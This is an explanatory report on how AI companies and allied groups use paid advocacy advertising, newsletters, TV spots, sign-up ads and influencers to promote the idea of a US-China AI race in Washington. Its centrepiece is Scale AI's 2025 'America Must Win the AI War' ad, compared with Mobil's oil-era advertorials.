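# How AI companies use advertising to shape Washington's policy on the US-China AI race

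## Advocacy advertising and the idea of an AI race with China

An advocacy advertisement is a paid message that promotes a policy rather than a product. In the United States, artificial intelligence (AI) companies, their investors and the groups they fund buy such advertisements in newspapers, on television and online. Many argue that the United States and China are competing for a lead in AI that one of them can win, a contest usually called the AI race, and that Washington must make sure America wins it. For example, on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the data company Scale AI bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

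Companies bought newspaper ads to influence policy long before anyone spoke of an AI race. Mobil Oil did so nearly every week from the early 1970s. Two US Supreme Court rulings, in 1964 and 1978, established that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers paid political messages. The idea of an AI race with China dates from 2017.

### What counts as an advocacy advertisement

Sponsors buy advocacy advertising to influence laws, budgets or the public mood, rather than to sell a product. The business historian David Vogel defines it by its aim of winning people over to a company's position on a public question. Henderson (2025) adopts his definition in *Put Your Money Where the Kids Are*, a history of Mobil's public relations. Unions, charities and campaign committees also use advocacy advertising.

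The distinction between advocacy and product advertising affects taxes. At a US Senate hearing in 1974, senators asked whether oil companies and utilities were deducting political messages as ordinary business publicity, which the rules did not allow. The distinction is less clear when the sponsor sells to the government. Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, so its advertisement urging the president to spend more on military AI comes close to a product advertisement aimed at one reader.

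In direct lobbying, a company's lobbyist meets a legislator or an official, mostly out of public view, and asks for a particular vote or clause. Advocacy advertising is a form of what political scientists call outside lobbying, in which an organisation tries to influence officials through the public or the press. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) cites research by Kollman that ranks paid editorials as the second most common outside lobbying technique, after mobilising an organisation's own members.

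An open letter is closer to an advocacy advertisement. It is also addressed to officials in public, but unless someone pays to print it, it depends on editors' interest, and most of its influence comes from its signatories. A sponsor who buys a page chooses the wording, day and position. The newspaper can refuse the advertisement, but if it accepts, it runs the sponsor's text as written. Many cases combine the two forms. Scale AI's advertisement, for example, had a QR code that led to a letter from its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

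### Mobil's column in The New York Times

According to WNYC Studios' *The Birth of Climate Disinformation*, The New York Times opened its op-ed page to advertisers in 1970. The page sits opposite the editorials and carries outside opinion. Mobil soon became the best-known buyer, though accounts disagree about when its campaign began: The Nation's *Why Are ‘The New York Times’ and ‘The Washington Post’ Producing Ads* gives October 1970, Henderson says the weekly series started in mid-1971, and the public-relations firm Brunswick Group considers the advertisement of Thursday 13 January 1972 the real start. That advertisement filled the bottom-right quarter of the page with a bold headline, eleven paragraphs and no pictures, and only the Mobil logo identified it as an advertisement. A Mobil piece appeared in the same corner almost every Thursday for the rest of the decade. The trade calls this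 format an "advertorial", from "advertisement" and "editorial".

Herbert Schmertz, the vice president who ran Mobil's public affairs, wanted the company's advocacy ads to read like the columns beside them. Under headlines such as "All in favor of unemployment, please rise", Mobil defended oil profits, attacked national energy policy and pointed to the jobs the industry created. Drilled, a climate news outlet, says Mobil moved from advertising gasoline and motor oil to advertising ideas about how the economy and its rules should work.

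Henderson writes that Mobil placed the series in the Times to reach high-level policy makers. In an internal review published by Climate Files, Mobil's staff called the editorial section a "must-read" for opinion leaders. A page in such a paper reaches few voters, but its readers include officials, their staff and the journalists who decide what other people read about. Advertising there also put Mobil's case beside coverage the company disliked.

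Mobil advertised more widely when the stakes rose. It added weekly space in The Washington Post and several other large papers, ran its advertisements in 103 newspapers during the oil crisis of 1973–4, and did much the same in 1976 while Congress debated a bill to break up the oil companies. At the 1974 hearing, a public-interest group called the Media Access Project matched the dates of oil-industry advertisements to the industry's legislative aims, including the Trans-Alaska pipeline and the end of price controls. Such timing is good evidence of what a sponsor wants but much weaker evidence that the advertisements worked. The break-up bill failed, but it could have failed for many other reasons.

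Mobil's own staff saw a "substantial change" in the Times's editorials towards Mobil's positions but conceded, in a line that The Nation quotes, that "we can't prove a direct relationship". They were also judging their own work, during a decade when two oil shocks changed many people's minds about energy independently of Mobil's ads. Some professionals thought the method backfired. Richard Cheney, a public-relations executive, compared it in 1988 to a street fight in which bystanders don't take sides and just want the fighting to stop.

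Mobil paid $3,500 for its weekly quarter-page advertisement, or about $20,000 in recent money, according to Brunswick Group. A Hartford Courant profile gives the same price and puts Schmertz's total budget at $21 million a year, including $6 million for issue advertising. The company's later pieces on climate change cost roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, according to Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*. These are old prices for part of a page, and regular buyers get discounts, so they are only a rough guide to what a full page costs now. They still suggest that the space is cheap compared with what is at stake in the policies.

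Researchers have also tested whether a sponsor's claims about climate change were true. Supran and Oreskes collected 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged ExxonMobil, including internal papers, scientific publications and 36 advertorials from the Times. They coded each one for its position on whether global warming is real and caused by humans. They did not count doubts about the reality of warming up to 1990 or about the human cause up to 1995, because those were the years in which the UN's climate panel reached those conclusions. By this measure, 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, while 12% of the advertorials acknowledged it and 81% expressed doubt.

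ExxonMobil rejects the charge that it suppressed climate research. The study also treats the three companies as one, so some of the internal papers may come from a different firm than the one that bought the advertisement. Even so, the gap between the advertisements and the internal papers is very large. Researchers can use the same method on any sponsor by comparing its advertisements with what its own specialists write when they are not trying to persuade the public.

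### Why the law protects paid political messages

On 29 March 1960 a committee that supported Martin Luther King paid about $4,800 for a full-page ad in The New York Times. The ad, titled "Heed Their Rising Voices", accused Southern authorities of meeting student protests with a "wave of terror" and appealed for money above a list of 64 names. It contained errors. Police had arrested King four times, not seven, and the students had sung the national anthem, not the song named in the ad. L. B. Sullivan, the elected commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel, and a jury awarded him $500,000. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, nobody at the Times had checked the ad's text, even against the paper's own reporting.

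In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court unanimously rejected one of the arguments against the Times, that free-speech guarantees do not cover a paid "commercial" advertisement, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *The New York Times v. Sullivan*. Justice William Brennan reasoned that the advertisement was not commercial in the relevant sense because the committee had used it to inform, to protest and to seek support for a cause of the highest public interest. He then set the rule the case is remembered for, that a public official can win damages for a false statement about official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

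An honest mistake in a political advertisement is hard to punish. Claims about China's spending on AI, or about when machines will outthink people, rarely defame anyone, so libel law seldom applies to them and it is left to readers and reporters to check them.

Sullivan's opponents were activists and a newspaper. The U.S. Supreme Court took up political spending by business corporations in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Two banks and three companies, including Gillette, wanted to spend money to oppose a ballot proposal that would allow a graduated income tax in Massachusetts. State law made this a crime unless the question materially affected the corporation's business, and the law said that a question solely about taxing individuals never did. A company risked a $50,000 fine, and its officers risked a year in prison.

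By five votes to four, the Court struck the law down. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". Among the things that a contrary rule might forbid, he listed informational advertising on the worldwide energy problem, which was Mobil's subject. Powell had cared about this for some time. In 1971, shortly before he joined the Court, he had written a memorandum for the US Chamber of Commerce that urged businesses to buy advertisements in defence of the free-enterprise system. (Henderson found no mention of it in the Mobil papers available to her, so it would be wrong to call it the origin of Mobil's campaign.)

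The majority left some room for limits on corporate spending. It noted that no one had shown that corporate money was overwhelming the state's referendums. It also said that the danger of corruption it had recognised in elections for office does not arise when people vote on an issue. Justice Byron White, in dissent, would have let states restrict corporate spending on political causes not closely tied to the company's business. AI companies' advertising about AI regulation would probably pass even White's test, since regulation affects them directly.

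The organisations that now pay for many AI campaigns still differ in whether they spend on issues or on candidates. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on policy and need not publish its donors. Political spending whose original donors stay hidden is called dark money.

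### Where the race story came from

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Later that year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Arthur Herman, in a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Ke's defeat as the moment that galvanised China.

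Most of the American side of this history comes from an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the idea of an AI race. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded think tanks that helped shape US policy on China and AI. The events the article lists are easy to verify, but its interpretation of people's motives deserves more caution.

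Alarm in Washington soon followed the Chinese plan, and companies paid to spread some of it. The defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They compared the contest with the space race and judged it at least as consequential. The article was advocacy advertising, like Mobil's pieces in the Times, so this kind of advertising promoted the idea of an AI race almost from the start. Booz Allen stood to gain government work from the alarm, which is a reason to check its claims. The company has also stood by them, and in December 2025 its chief executive was still warning, in an interview with The Washington Times (2025), about China pulling ahead.

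OpenAI made a more specific claim in private. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. One official later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one official's judgement, reported second-hand, but it shows that scepticism about the companies promoting the idea of a race is as old as the idea itself.

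In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had exploited Facebook users' data. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and argued that American limits on techniques such as facial recognition would leave the country behind. Transformer interprets this as an attempt to head off regulation, which fits the timing, since senators were considering new rules. But Chinese internet firms were real competitors, so his claim could be both self-interested and correct. By 2019 the Pentagon was using the argument too, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

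The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave official standing to the idea of an AI race with China. Congress had created the commission to advise on AI and defence, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 the commissioners reported that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal research money, a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In this report, export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

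Transformer calls the commission "stacked with industry insiders", and larger Pentagon budgets would benefit companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. Commercial interest does not easily explain the recommendation on export controls, however, because such controls cost American equipment makers some of their sales. The commission included both people with a commercial interest in the race and people worried about security, and outsiders cannot separate the two groups' influence from the report alone. Schmidt went on to chair the Special Competitive Studies Project, which holds an annual AI exhibition in Washington. Goldman (2025) visited the exhibition and a nearby industry gala for Fortune magazine and reported in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it* that the race with China was "front and center" at both.

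Neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning the AI race would mean, according to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group. Two definitions compete in Washington. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior officials under President Biden came to see it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which might give the first country to achieve it lasting dominance. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, preferred to measure the race by adoption, with America winning if the world runs on American technology.

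How people measure the AI race affects which Chinese products they see as threatening. On the day of Trump's 2025 inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The leading models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, available only through the developer's own service or its partners. People who measure the race by adoption have reason to worry about a good, free Chinese model even if it trails the American ones, while those who expect a race to AGI will care more about who has the strongest model and how many advanced chips China can buy to train the next one.

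## Scale AI's "America must win the AI war" advertisement

Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration. According to Transformer, it showed one sentence, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", above a QR code. Mobil's advertisements in The New York Times used to contain paragraphs of argument, but Scale published its argument on its website, in a letter from Alexandr Wang that made five requests to the new administration.

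Scale AI promised to share the letter with the president and leaders in Congress and the technology industry, so it did not need the newspaper to deliver it. The advertisement mainly served to get the letter news coverage. At three that morning, Albergotti (2025) published an exclusive interview with Wang, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, on the news site Semafor.

Wang told Albergotti that the new White House wanted to move fast on technology and was asking the industry for advice. "They're listening," he said. He could already reach the administration without an advertisement. Over the weekend he had talked with people joining it, including some cabinet secretaries, and on Monday he was a guest at the inauguration, along with Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. But an advertisement in the capital's main newspaper could also reach congressional staff and reporters, who had not been in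 those conversations.

The slogan was at least eighteen months old when the advertisement ran. Wang testified on military AI in July 2023, and the record of the hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023), includes his essay "The AI War and How to Win It".

Wang's interest in the US-China AI race predates the advertisement. He grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents worked as physicists at the national laboratory, and he started Scale in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT. In 2018 an investor took him to visit Chinese AI companies. At a think-tank event in May 2025, he recalled that all of them were working on facial recognition and surveillance and were very good at it (CSIS, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). Scale then took on military work when much of Silicon Valley did not want it. Investors were sceptical, and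 some employees left over the decision.

This is Wang's own account, but it is some evidence that he believes what he says, since defence work did not look lucrative in those years. By 2025 the policies he believed in also benefited his company.

### What Scale sold

Scale's main product is training data. Its contractors label raw material, for example by marking stop lights in street photographs, or write and correct examples that a model can learn from. The company began with data for self-driving cars and moved on to chatbots. In April 2025 Wang told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were customers. Scale's marketplace of data workers paid out nearly $500 million worldwide in 2024, according to *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025).

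Scale also tests the reliability of AI models for customers and builds AI software for companies and the military. Transformer reports that Scale made a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. By April 2025, Scale also held the prime contract for Thunderforge, a Pentagon program that uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in military planning. *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025) reported that data was still Scale's biggest source of revenue that June.

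### The five requests

Wang's letter began with the federal budget. He divides the inputs to AI progress into compute (processing power), data and algorithms (the methods computers use to learn). He wrote that the leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the US government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. He wanted the government to move towards the companies' split and then outspend China on putting AI to use.

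The companies' split would benefit Scale. If algorithms take 90% of the money, compute and data share the other 10%, so data gets less than 10%. Under that split, data would get 30%, so spending on what Scale sells would more than triple even if Congress didn't increase the total. Chipmakers and cloud companies would gain even more, because compute would go from under 10% to 60%. The people who do the government's algorithm research, which Albergotti describes as academic and theoretical, would keep a ninth of their current funding if the total stayed the same.

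Wang's argument for the change is reasonable. He told CSIS that OpenAI's early language models improved mostly because the company put more data and compute into the same algorithm, and he argues that a government that pays almost entirely for theory will end up with few working systems. The weak point is his assumption that a government should invest like a company. Companies can spend little on basic research partly because universities do it and publish the results. If Washington divided its spending the same way, it would fund less of the basic research that companies leave to others.

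Wang's request about government data fits Scale's business of preparing data for AI just as closely. He asked for executive action requiring every federal agency to become "AI-ready" by 2027, because agencies hold enormous amounts of data in forms that AI systems cannot easily use. In April he went further and asked Congress for a "National AI Data Reserve", a central store for all agencies, and for at least one large program of AI agents in every agency within a year. The problem he describes may well be real. He told the committee that agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI and that none had made meaningful progress in putting it to work.

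Wang's request on safety would also bring Scale work. He asked the White House to have agencies look for gaps in the existing rules, and to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards for testing AI systems. Scale sells such tests. It was building a test and evaluation framework for the Pentagon, and in February 2025, the month after the advertisement, NIST's US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models. However, someone who worried about AI risk and had nothing to sell might have asked for the same standards. At CSIS, Wang continued to defend the safety institutes and complained that people mistake them for "cells of doomers".

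The letter's workforce request is vague. Wang wanted a task force to review "all relevant regulations" so that the AI workforce could flourish in the United States. His April testimony made clearer that he meant workers who train, fine-tune and evaluate AI systems, and that he wanted policies "flexible enough" for this new kind of work. He did not name the rules he had in mind. Scale depends on hundreds of thousands of such workers, whom Albergotti describes as contractors. Flexible rules could hold down Scale's costs, though they would do little to raise demand for its services.

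Only the energy request has no obvious link to anything Scale sold. Wang asked for a plan, within the first 100 days, to produce the cheapest energy in the world. Scale would benefit indirectly because its biggest customers need electricity for their data centres, but so would many other companies.

When the White House asked for ideas on American science policy, Scale AI openly said it had focused its answers on the points "most relevant to our business model". Most companies focus their answers this way when a government consults them. The letter therefore reflects close knowledge of the data business, but it probably gives data more importance than a chip designer or university researcher would.

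### Where the numbers come from

Wang names no source for any of the figures in the letter, including his claim that China's government spends about ten times as much as the American government on "AI implementation and adoption". At the 2023 hearing, he had told the subcommittee that China was on track to spend only roughly three times as much on AI as the US government, according to AFCEA's *AI*, an article from an association for military communications and electronics. He also compared the two armed forces at that hearing, in figures that Defense One (2023) reported. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had studied the Chinese side of that comparison.

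| Who and when | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, July 2023 | China spends about 3 times as much | The two governments' total spending on AI |
| Wang, July 2023 | 1–2% against 0.1–0.2% | AI's share of the Chinese and American military budgets |
| Wang, January 2025 | China spends about 10 times as much | The two governments' spending on putting AI to use |
| CSET, on 2020 contracts | Roughly equal | The two militaries' spending on AI |

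China's government could be outspending the US government threefold on AI overall and tenfold on adoption. Suppose the US government spends $100 on AI and puts 90% of it into research, as Wang says, leaving $10 for adoption. China's government would spend $300 in total, and would need to put only $100 of that into adoption to spend ten times as much as the US. But adoption is a loose category, and nobody can check the tenfold figure without a definition.

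The ten may also have come from the military comparison, since 1–2% is ten times 0.1–0.2%. If so, Wang mistakenly treated a ratio of budget shares as a ratio of dollar amounts. By common estimates, the Pentagon's budget is about three times the size of the Chinese military's, so a tenfold gap in shares would be roughly a threefold gap in dollars. Wang's letter doesn't include the calculation, so this is a guess.

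CSET's study gives less support for alarm about spending. It examined procurement records that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts from April to November that year related to AI or autonomy, which is close to the top of Wang's range. CSET estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI and judged this "roughly equivalent" to US military spending on AI. Even so, it called the PLA's progress in buying AI systems extraordinary. The $1.6 billion is a minimum, because much of what the PLA buys is secret, and the data were more than four years old when Wang's letter came out. Equal spending in 2020 doesn't rule out a Chinese lead in 2025, but it is evidence against a tenfold gap between the two militaries at that time.

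Wang's claims also changed as people repeated them. AFCEA quotes him comparing China with "the U.S. government", but in TIME the claim became that China spends three times more than "the U.S." on developing AI tools. Without the word "government", the claim is much bigger and almost certainly false, since American companies spend far more on AI than their government does.

Something similar happened with a figure Wang himself used later. He told the House committee in April 2025 that the PLA had issued 81 contracts to language-model companies in the first half of 2024. His footnote cites a South China Morning Post article that, judging by its web address, is about AI adoption in China's public sector, which includes many buyers besides the army. Three weeks later, at CSIS, he spoke of "over 81" PLA contracts for the whole year.

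Wang is the only source for the 90% figure for algorithms, which he gave in the letter and in his interview with Albergotti. The figure depends on what counts as algorithms. A university grant for AI research may pay for computing time and data collection as well as theory, so counting the whole grant as algorithms gives a higher figure than splitting it up.

The companies' 60/30/10 split is harder to believe as a description of total spending. Transformer reports that American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centres. If $200 billion of spending on compute were 60% of the total, the 30% for data would be $100 billion. Scale, one of the best-known suppliers, paid its data workers nearly $500 million in 2024, about 0.5% of that. The comparison is rough, because companies also collect data themselves and buy it from other suppliers, and they use their data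 centres for more than training models. But the gap is so large that the split probably describes something narrower, such as the budget for training a single model. Wang supplies most of the leading laboratories, so he is in a good position to know such budgets, but he also has the most to gain from a high figure for data.

Wang also writes that AI could bring 50 million new jobs and $15.7 trillion of global output by 2030. He introduces both figures with "estimates suggest" and "up to", so they are the top ends of forecasts that he does not identify. The output figure is for the whole world, and the letter doesn't estimate how much of it America would lose if China led. A country can gain a great deal from a technology that others developed first, so someone could accept both figures and still doubt that America is in a war it must win.

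### What Wang left out

The letter does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work). This probably helped Wang, because readers can agree with his five requests without any view on when machines will outthink people. The requests make sense if AI is a useful technology that the government has been slow to adopt.

It does leave the word "war" without much support. Ordinary competition in a useful technology has no end point, and a country that falls behind can catch up. The usual argument that a lead in AI might be permanent is that AI systems will help to improve AI systems, so a small lead will grow into a decisive one. Wang made a version of this argument tentatively at CSIS in May, saying that because AI compounds, there "might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic". In the letter, he warned that the United States risked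 "falling and staying behind" without explaining why it would stay behind.

As evidence that the danger was growing, he said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind American models in 2023 and no longer were. He did not name the models, and the claim depends heavily on how one measures the gap.

Export controls are also missing, although President Biden's officials had relied on them to slow China down. At CSIS, Wang called them a "complicated topic". He argued that Chinese laboratories had matched American models with far less computing power, so the country with the most chips would not necessarily win. This position is reasonable, and it also serves the commercial interests of Scale, which sells data.

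On safety, Wang asked for rules for each sector and each use of AI, along with the testing standards. In April he compared AI to a laptop, which can be used for research or hacking: the government punishes the hacking but doesn't restrict the laptop. Under that approach, most of the legal duties fall on whoever uses a model rather than the company that builds it. Critics worry about dangers in the model itself, such as an ability to help with weapons, which rules for hospitals or banks would not cover. Wang partly addressed this concern by asking for tests of the most advanced models for "unforeseen risks", but he did not ask for anything that would stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on the tests. In the Semafor interview, he said, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

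### Reception and what came next

Albergotti expected critics to call Wang's ideas self-interested hype and thought that would be "a huge mistake", because underrating AI could do so much harm to the United States. But a country can take AI very seriously and still decide that Scale's budget split is wrong.

A month after the advertisement, Wang spoke at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. When Axios asked the audience whether America must win the AI war, fewer than six people raised their hands to agree, and almost everyone else who voted disagreed, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025). Many people may not have voted, and the audience was international, while Wang had written his slogan for Washington. On the same day, Scale announced a deal with the government of Qatar, and a company that wants to sell to foreign governments has to be careful about calling AI competition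 a war. Wang told the audience that nearly every country would end up building on either American or Chinese technology, and that AI should reflect the cultures of the countries that use it.

He was already a familiar figure in Washington. In his mid-twenties he had co-hosted a private three-day retreat on AI and national security for Pentagon officials and investors (Fortune, 2025). At the April 2025 hearing, Representative Neal Dunn told him, "You're becoming a regular up here", according to a Japan Times article on his growing influence.

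In June 2025 news broke that Meta was negotiating to invest billions of dollars in Scale and that Wang would run a new Meta laboratory devoted to superintelligence, which his letter had not mentioned. The investment went ahead, and by November Wang was running Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2025). Goldman describes the deal as a standard way for large technology companies to hire a start-up's leaders and get access to its technology without buying the whole company, which makes it harder for antitrust regulators to intervene. She attributes the deal to Meta's need to catch up after its Llama 4 model disappointed. Nothing in her account suggests that the advertisement played a part.

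In December 2024, Trump picked Michael Kratsios, who had been a managing director at Scale AI, to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The advertisement ran a month later, so it can't have caused his selection. The connection still matters because the office collected companies' comments for the administration's AI Action Plan, a list of policies published in July 2025. Scale AI submitted recommendations and later wrote in *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" them. But companies have every reason to claim credit for policies they like, and plenty of others had also asked for less regulation, more energy and more government use of AI.

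Scale's sales to the Pentagon kept growing. It won a $100 million agreement in September 2025 and a $500 million contract in May 2026 for software to sift data and help with decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public-sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the earlier agreement. Tadross speaks for the supplier, but his explanation fits the Pentagon's earlier demand for AI. The Pentagon had been a Scale customer since at least 2022, and its annual request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion.

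## From newspaper pages to television, sign-up advertisements and paid influencers

Scale AI put its name on its full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, so readers could see who wanted America to win an AI war and look up what the company sold. Other sponsors have since committed much more money to television, online advertisements that collect supporters' names, and posts by social media personalities. In most of these channels, it is harder for the audience to find out who is paying.

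### Newspapers and Washington newsletters

Scale's page is the only well-documented full-page advertisement on AI policy that an AI company ran in an American newspaper in 2025 or 2026. Reporters seldom write about advertisements, so there may be others, but AI companies don't seem to have used newspapers regularly the way Mobil did.

Newspapers have also advertised against AI companies. According to Roth's *Major publishers call on the US government to ‘Stop AI Theft’*, hundreds of publishers, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, joined a campaign calling on the government to "make Big Tech pay for the content it takes". The publishers have a financial interest too, since they want AI companies to pay for the articles used in their models.

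A company can reach officials every morning by sponsoring an email newsletter. Politico's Playbook, a daily briefing on Washington politics, carried the line "Presented by Meta" at the top of Lippman's *Kamala Harris’ zombie fundraising* (2025) on 11 January 2025, nine days before Trump's inauguration. An edition from the previous November (Politico, 2024) included a message from Meta promoting its open-source AI (roughly what this report calls open-weight models) alongside coverage of admirals and senators discussing Russia and China. The message reads like a product advertisement, but Meta was giving the models away, and Playbook's readers included people who could influence whether companies would remain free to do so.

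The Media Tracker, a newsletter that follows advertising, listed Meta as the sponsor of five newsletters in a single week: two from Politico, two from Puck and one from Punchbowl News, which covers Congress. The sponsorships alone don't show that the advertisements were about AI, since Meta has plenty of other business in Washington.

These newsletters have small audiences. By late 2021, at least 3,000 people had signed up for Punchbowl's $300 annual membership and around 100,000 received the free version, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine explains that Punchbowl can still sell valuable advertising space to lobbyists because its readers are so powerful. Sponsors reach the same kind of reader that Mobil wanted. Readers see the sponsor's name, but not how much it paid.

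### Television and streaming

In May 2025 the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, released a television advertisement called "Values". It begins by saying that "America is in a race with China", describes China's vision as one of censorship, oppression and control, and warns that America must not lose. The group told Axios that it had put a seven-figure sum behind the advertisement and would run it on cable, streaming services and social media. Axios also cited a Washington Post report that Meta had given the group millions of dollars.

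The ad identifies its sponsor as the American Edge Project, a name that gives no hint of Meta. The script claims that the country leading in "both open- and closed-source" AI will define the future. The quoted phrase comes from a policy dispute that mattered to Meta, then the best-known American developer of open models.

In the lines that Axios quotes, the group does not ask for any particular law. The advertisement ends with a call to "protect our competitive edge", which could be used to argue for funding research, dropping a safety rule or tightening export controls. The message is therefore easy to agree with and useful for almost any later request. The group also gave the advertisement to Axios first, much as Wang had given Semafor his interview, and so reached policy staff who might never see it on television.

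Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group, is the policy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC funded mostly by technology investors and executives. Someone familiar with the group's plans told Axios that it would spend eight figures, or at least $10 million, on advertising between its launch in late 2025 and the following spring. The advertisements would argue for federal AI rules in place of separate state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

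Leading the Future itself spends on elections, where advertisements may not mention AI at all. One super PAC advertisement praised an Oregon Democrat for "Standing up to big pharma", and another quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican. The AI industry paid for both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), but viewers would have to look up the super PAC's donors to discover the connection to AI. Two networks of super PACs had spent more than $37 million on congressional races by June 2026, according to the same article. One network has links to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, which favours stricter regulation.

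Anthropic has also put $20 million into a network that includes Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

### Sign-up advertisements

Build American AI says that more than 500,000 people have joined it as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found in Google and Meta data that, by the beginning of March 2026, the group's online sign-up advertisements had drawn between 10 and 12 million views and cost between $500,000 and $600,000. The advertisements asked viewers to give their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

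If every name came from these advertisements, the group paid between $1.00 and $1.20 for each name. At about 5 cents a view, that means one view in every 20 to 24 produced a name, a very high rate for online advertising. Some of the names probably came from elsewhere, such as other organisations' mailing lists. If the advertisements brought in only half of them, each of those names cost between $2.00 and $2.40. Transformer says only that advertising "appears to be the primary way" the group built its list, which Leading the Future's heads have since put at close to a million names.

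Even at the higher price, this is cheap. For about half a million dollars, the sponsor gets a mailing list and a number to quote to members of Congress.

Build American AI seems to be copying Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) group that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase set up. Stand With Crypto gave candidates letter grades for their views on cryptocurrency and organised local chapters whose members wrote to and called their representatives. It also took supporters to the Capitol at least four times. Coinbase was also one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a super PAC that helped make cryptocurrency the biggest industry spender in the 2024 general election. Stand With Crypto and Fairshake had no formal connection but often worked towards the same ends. Chris Lehane, who often gets credit for designing this strategy, is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer.

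Transformer doubts that many of Stand With Crypto's supporters became effective organisers, but the list of supporters still helped the industry. Politicians who dismissed the industry's demands risked seeming to dismiss voters as well, and journalists who doubted that "crypto voters" existed had to mention the group's numbers. Such a list may help AI companies even more, because many voters in both parties resent the influence of technology billionaires.

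The names are evidence of support only for what people thought they were signing. Some of the advertisements made Build American AI look like a supporter of regulation. One said that "Congress must act now", and another asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. The group has not published details of that standard, and the letter it wrote for supporters to send to legislators asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Other advertisements openly opposed state-by-state rules. Many of those who signed up are probably real people who want America to stay ahead of China, but they may not want Congress to override their own state's AI laws.

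Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, calls the list "vaporware". His group also describes itself flatteringly, as an opponent of "Big Tech", although Transformer points out that its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, is a technology company worth $380 billion.

### Paid influencers

In spring 2026, Build American AI began paying people with large social media followings to promote its message. *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, an IBTimes UK summary of a WIRED report, describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle creators included praise for American AI in posts about family routines or productivity. In the second, creators were to present China's progress as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security. Suggested scripts had them raise the subject while cooking or looking after children.

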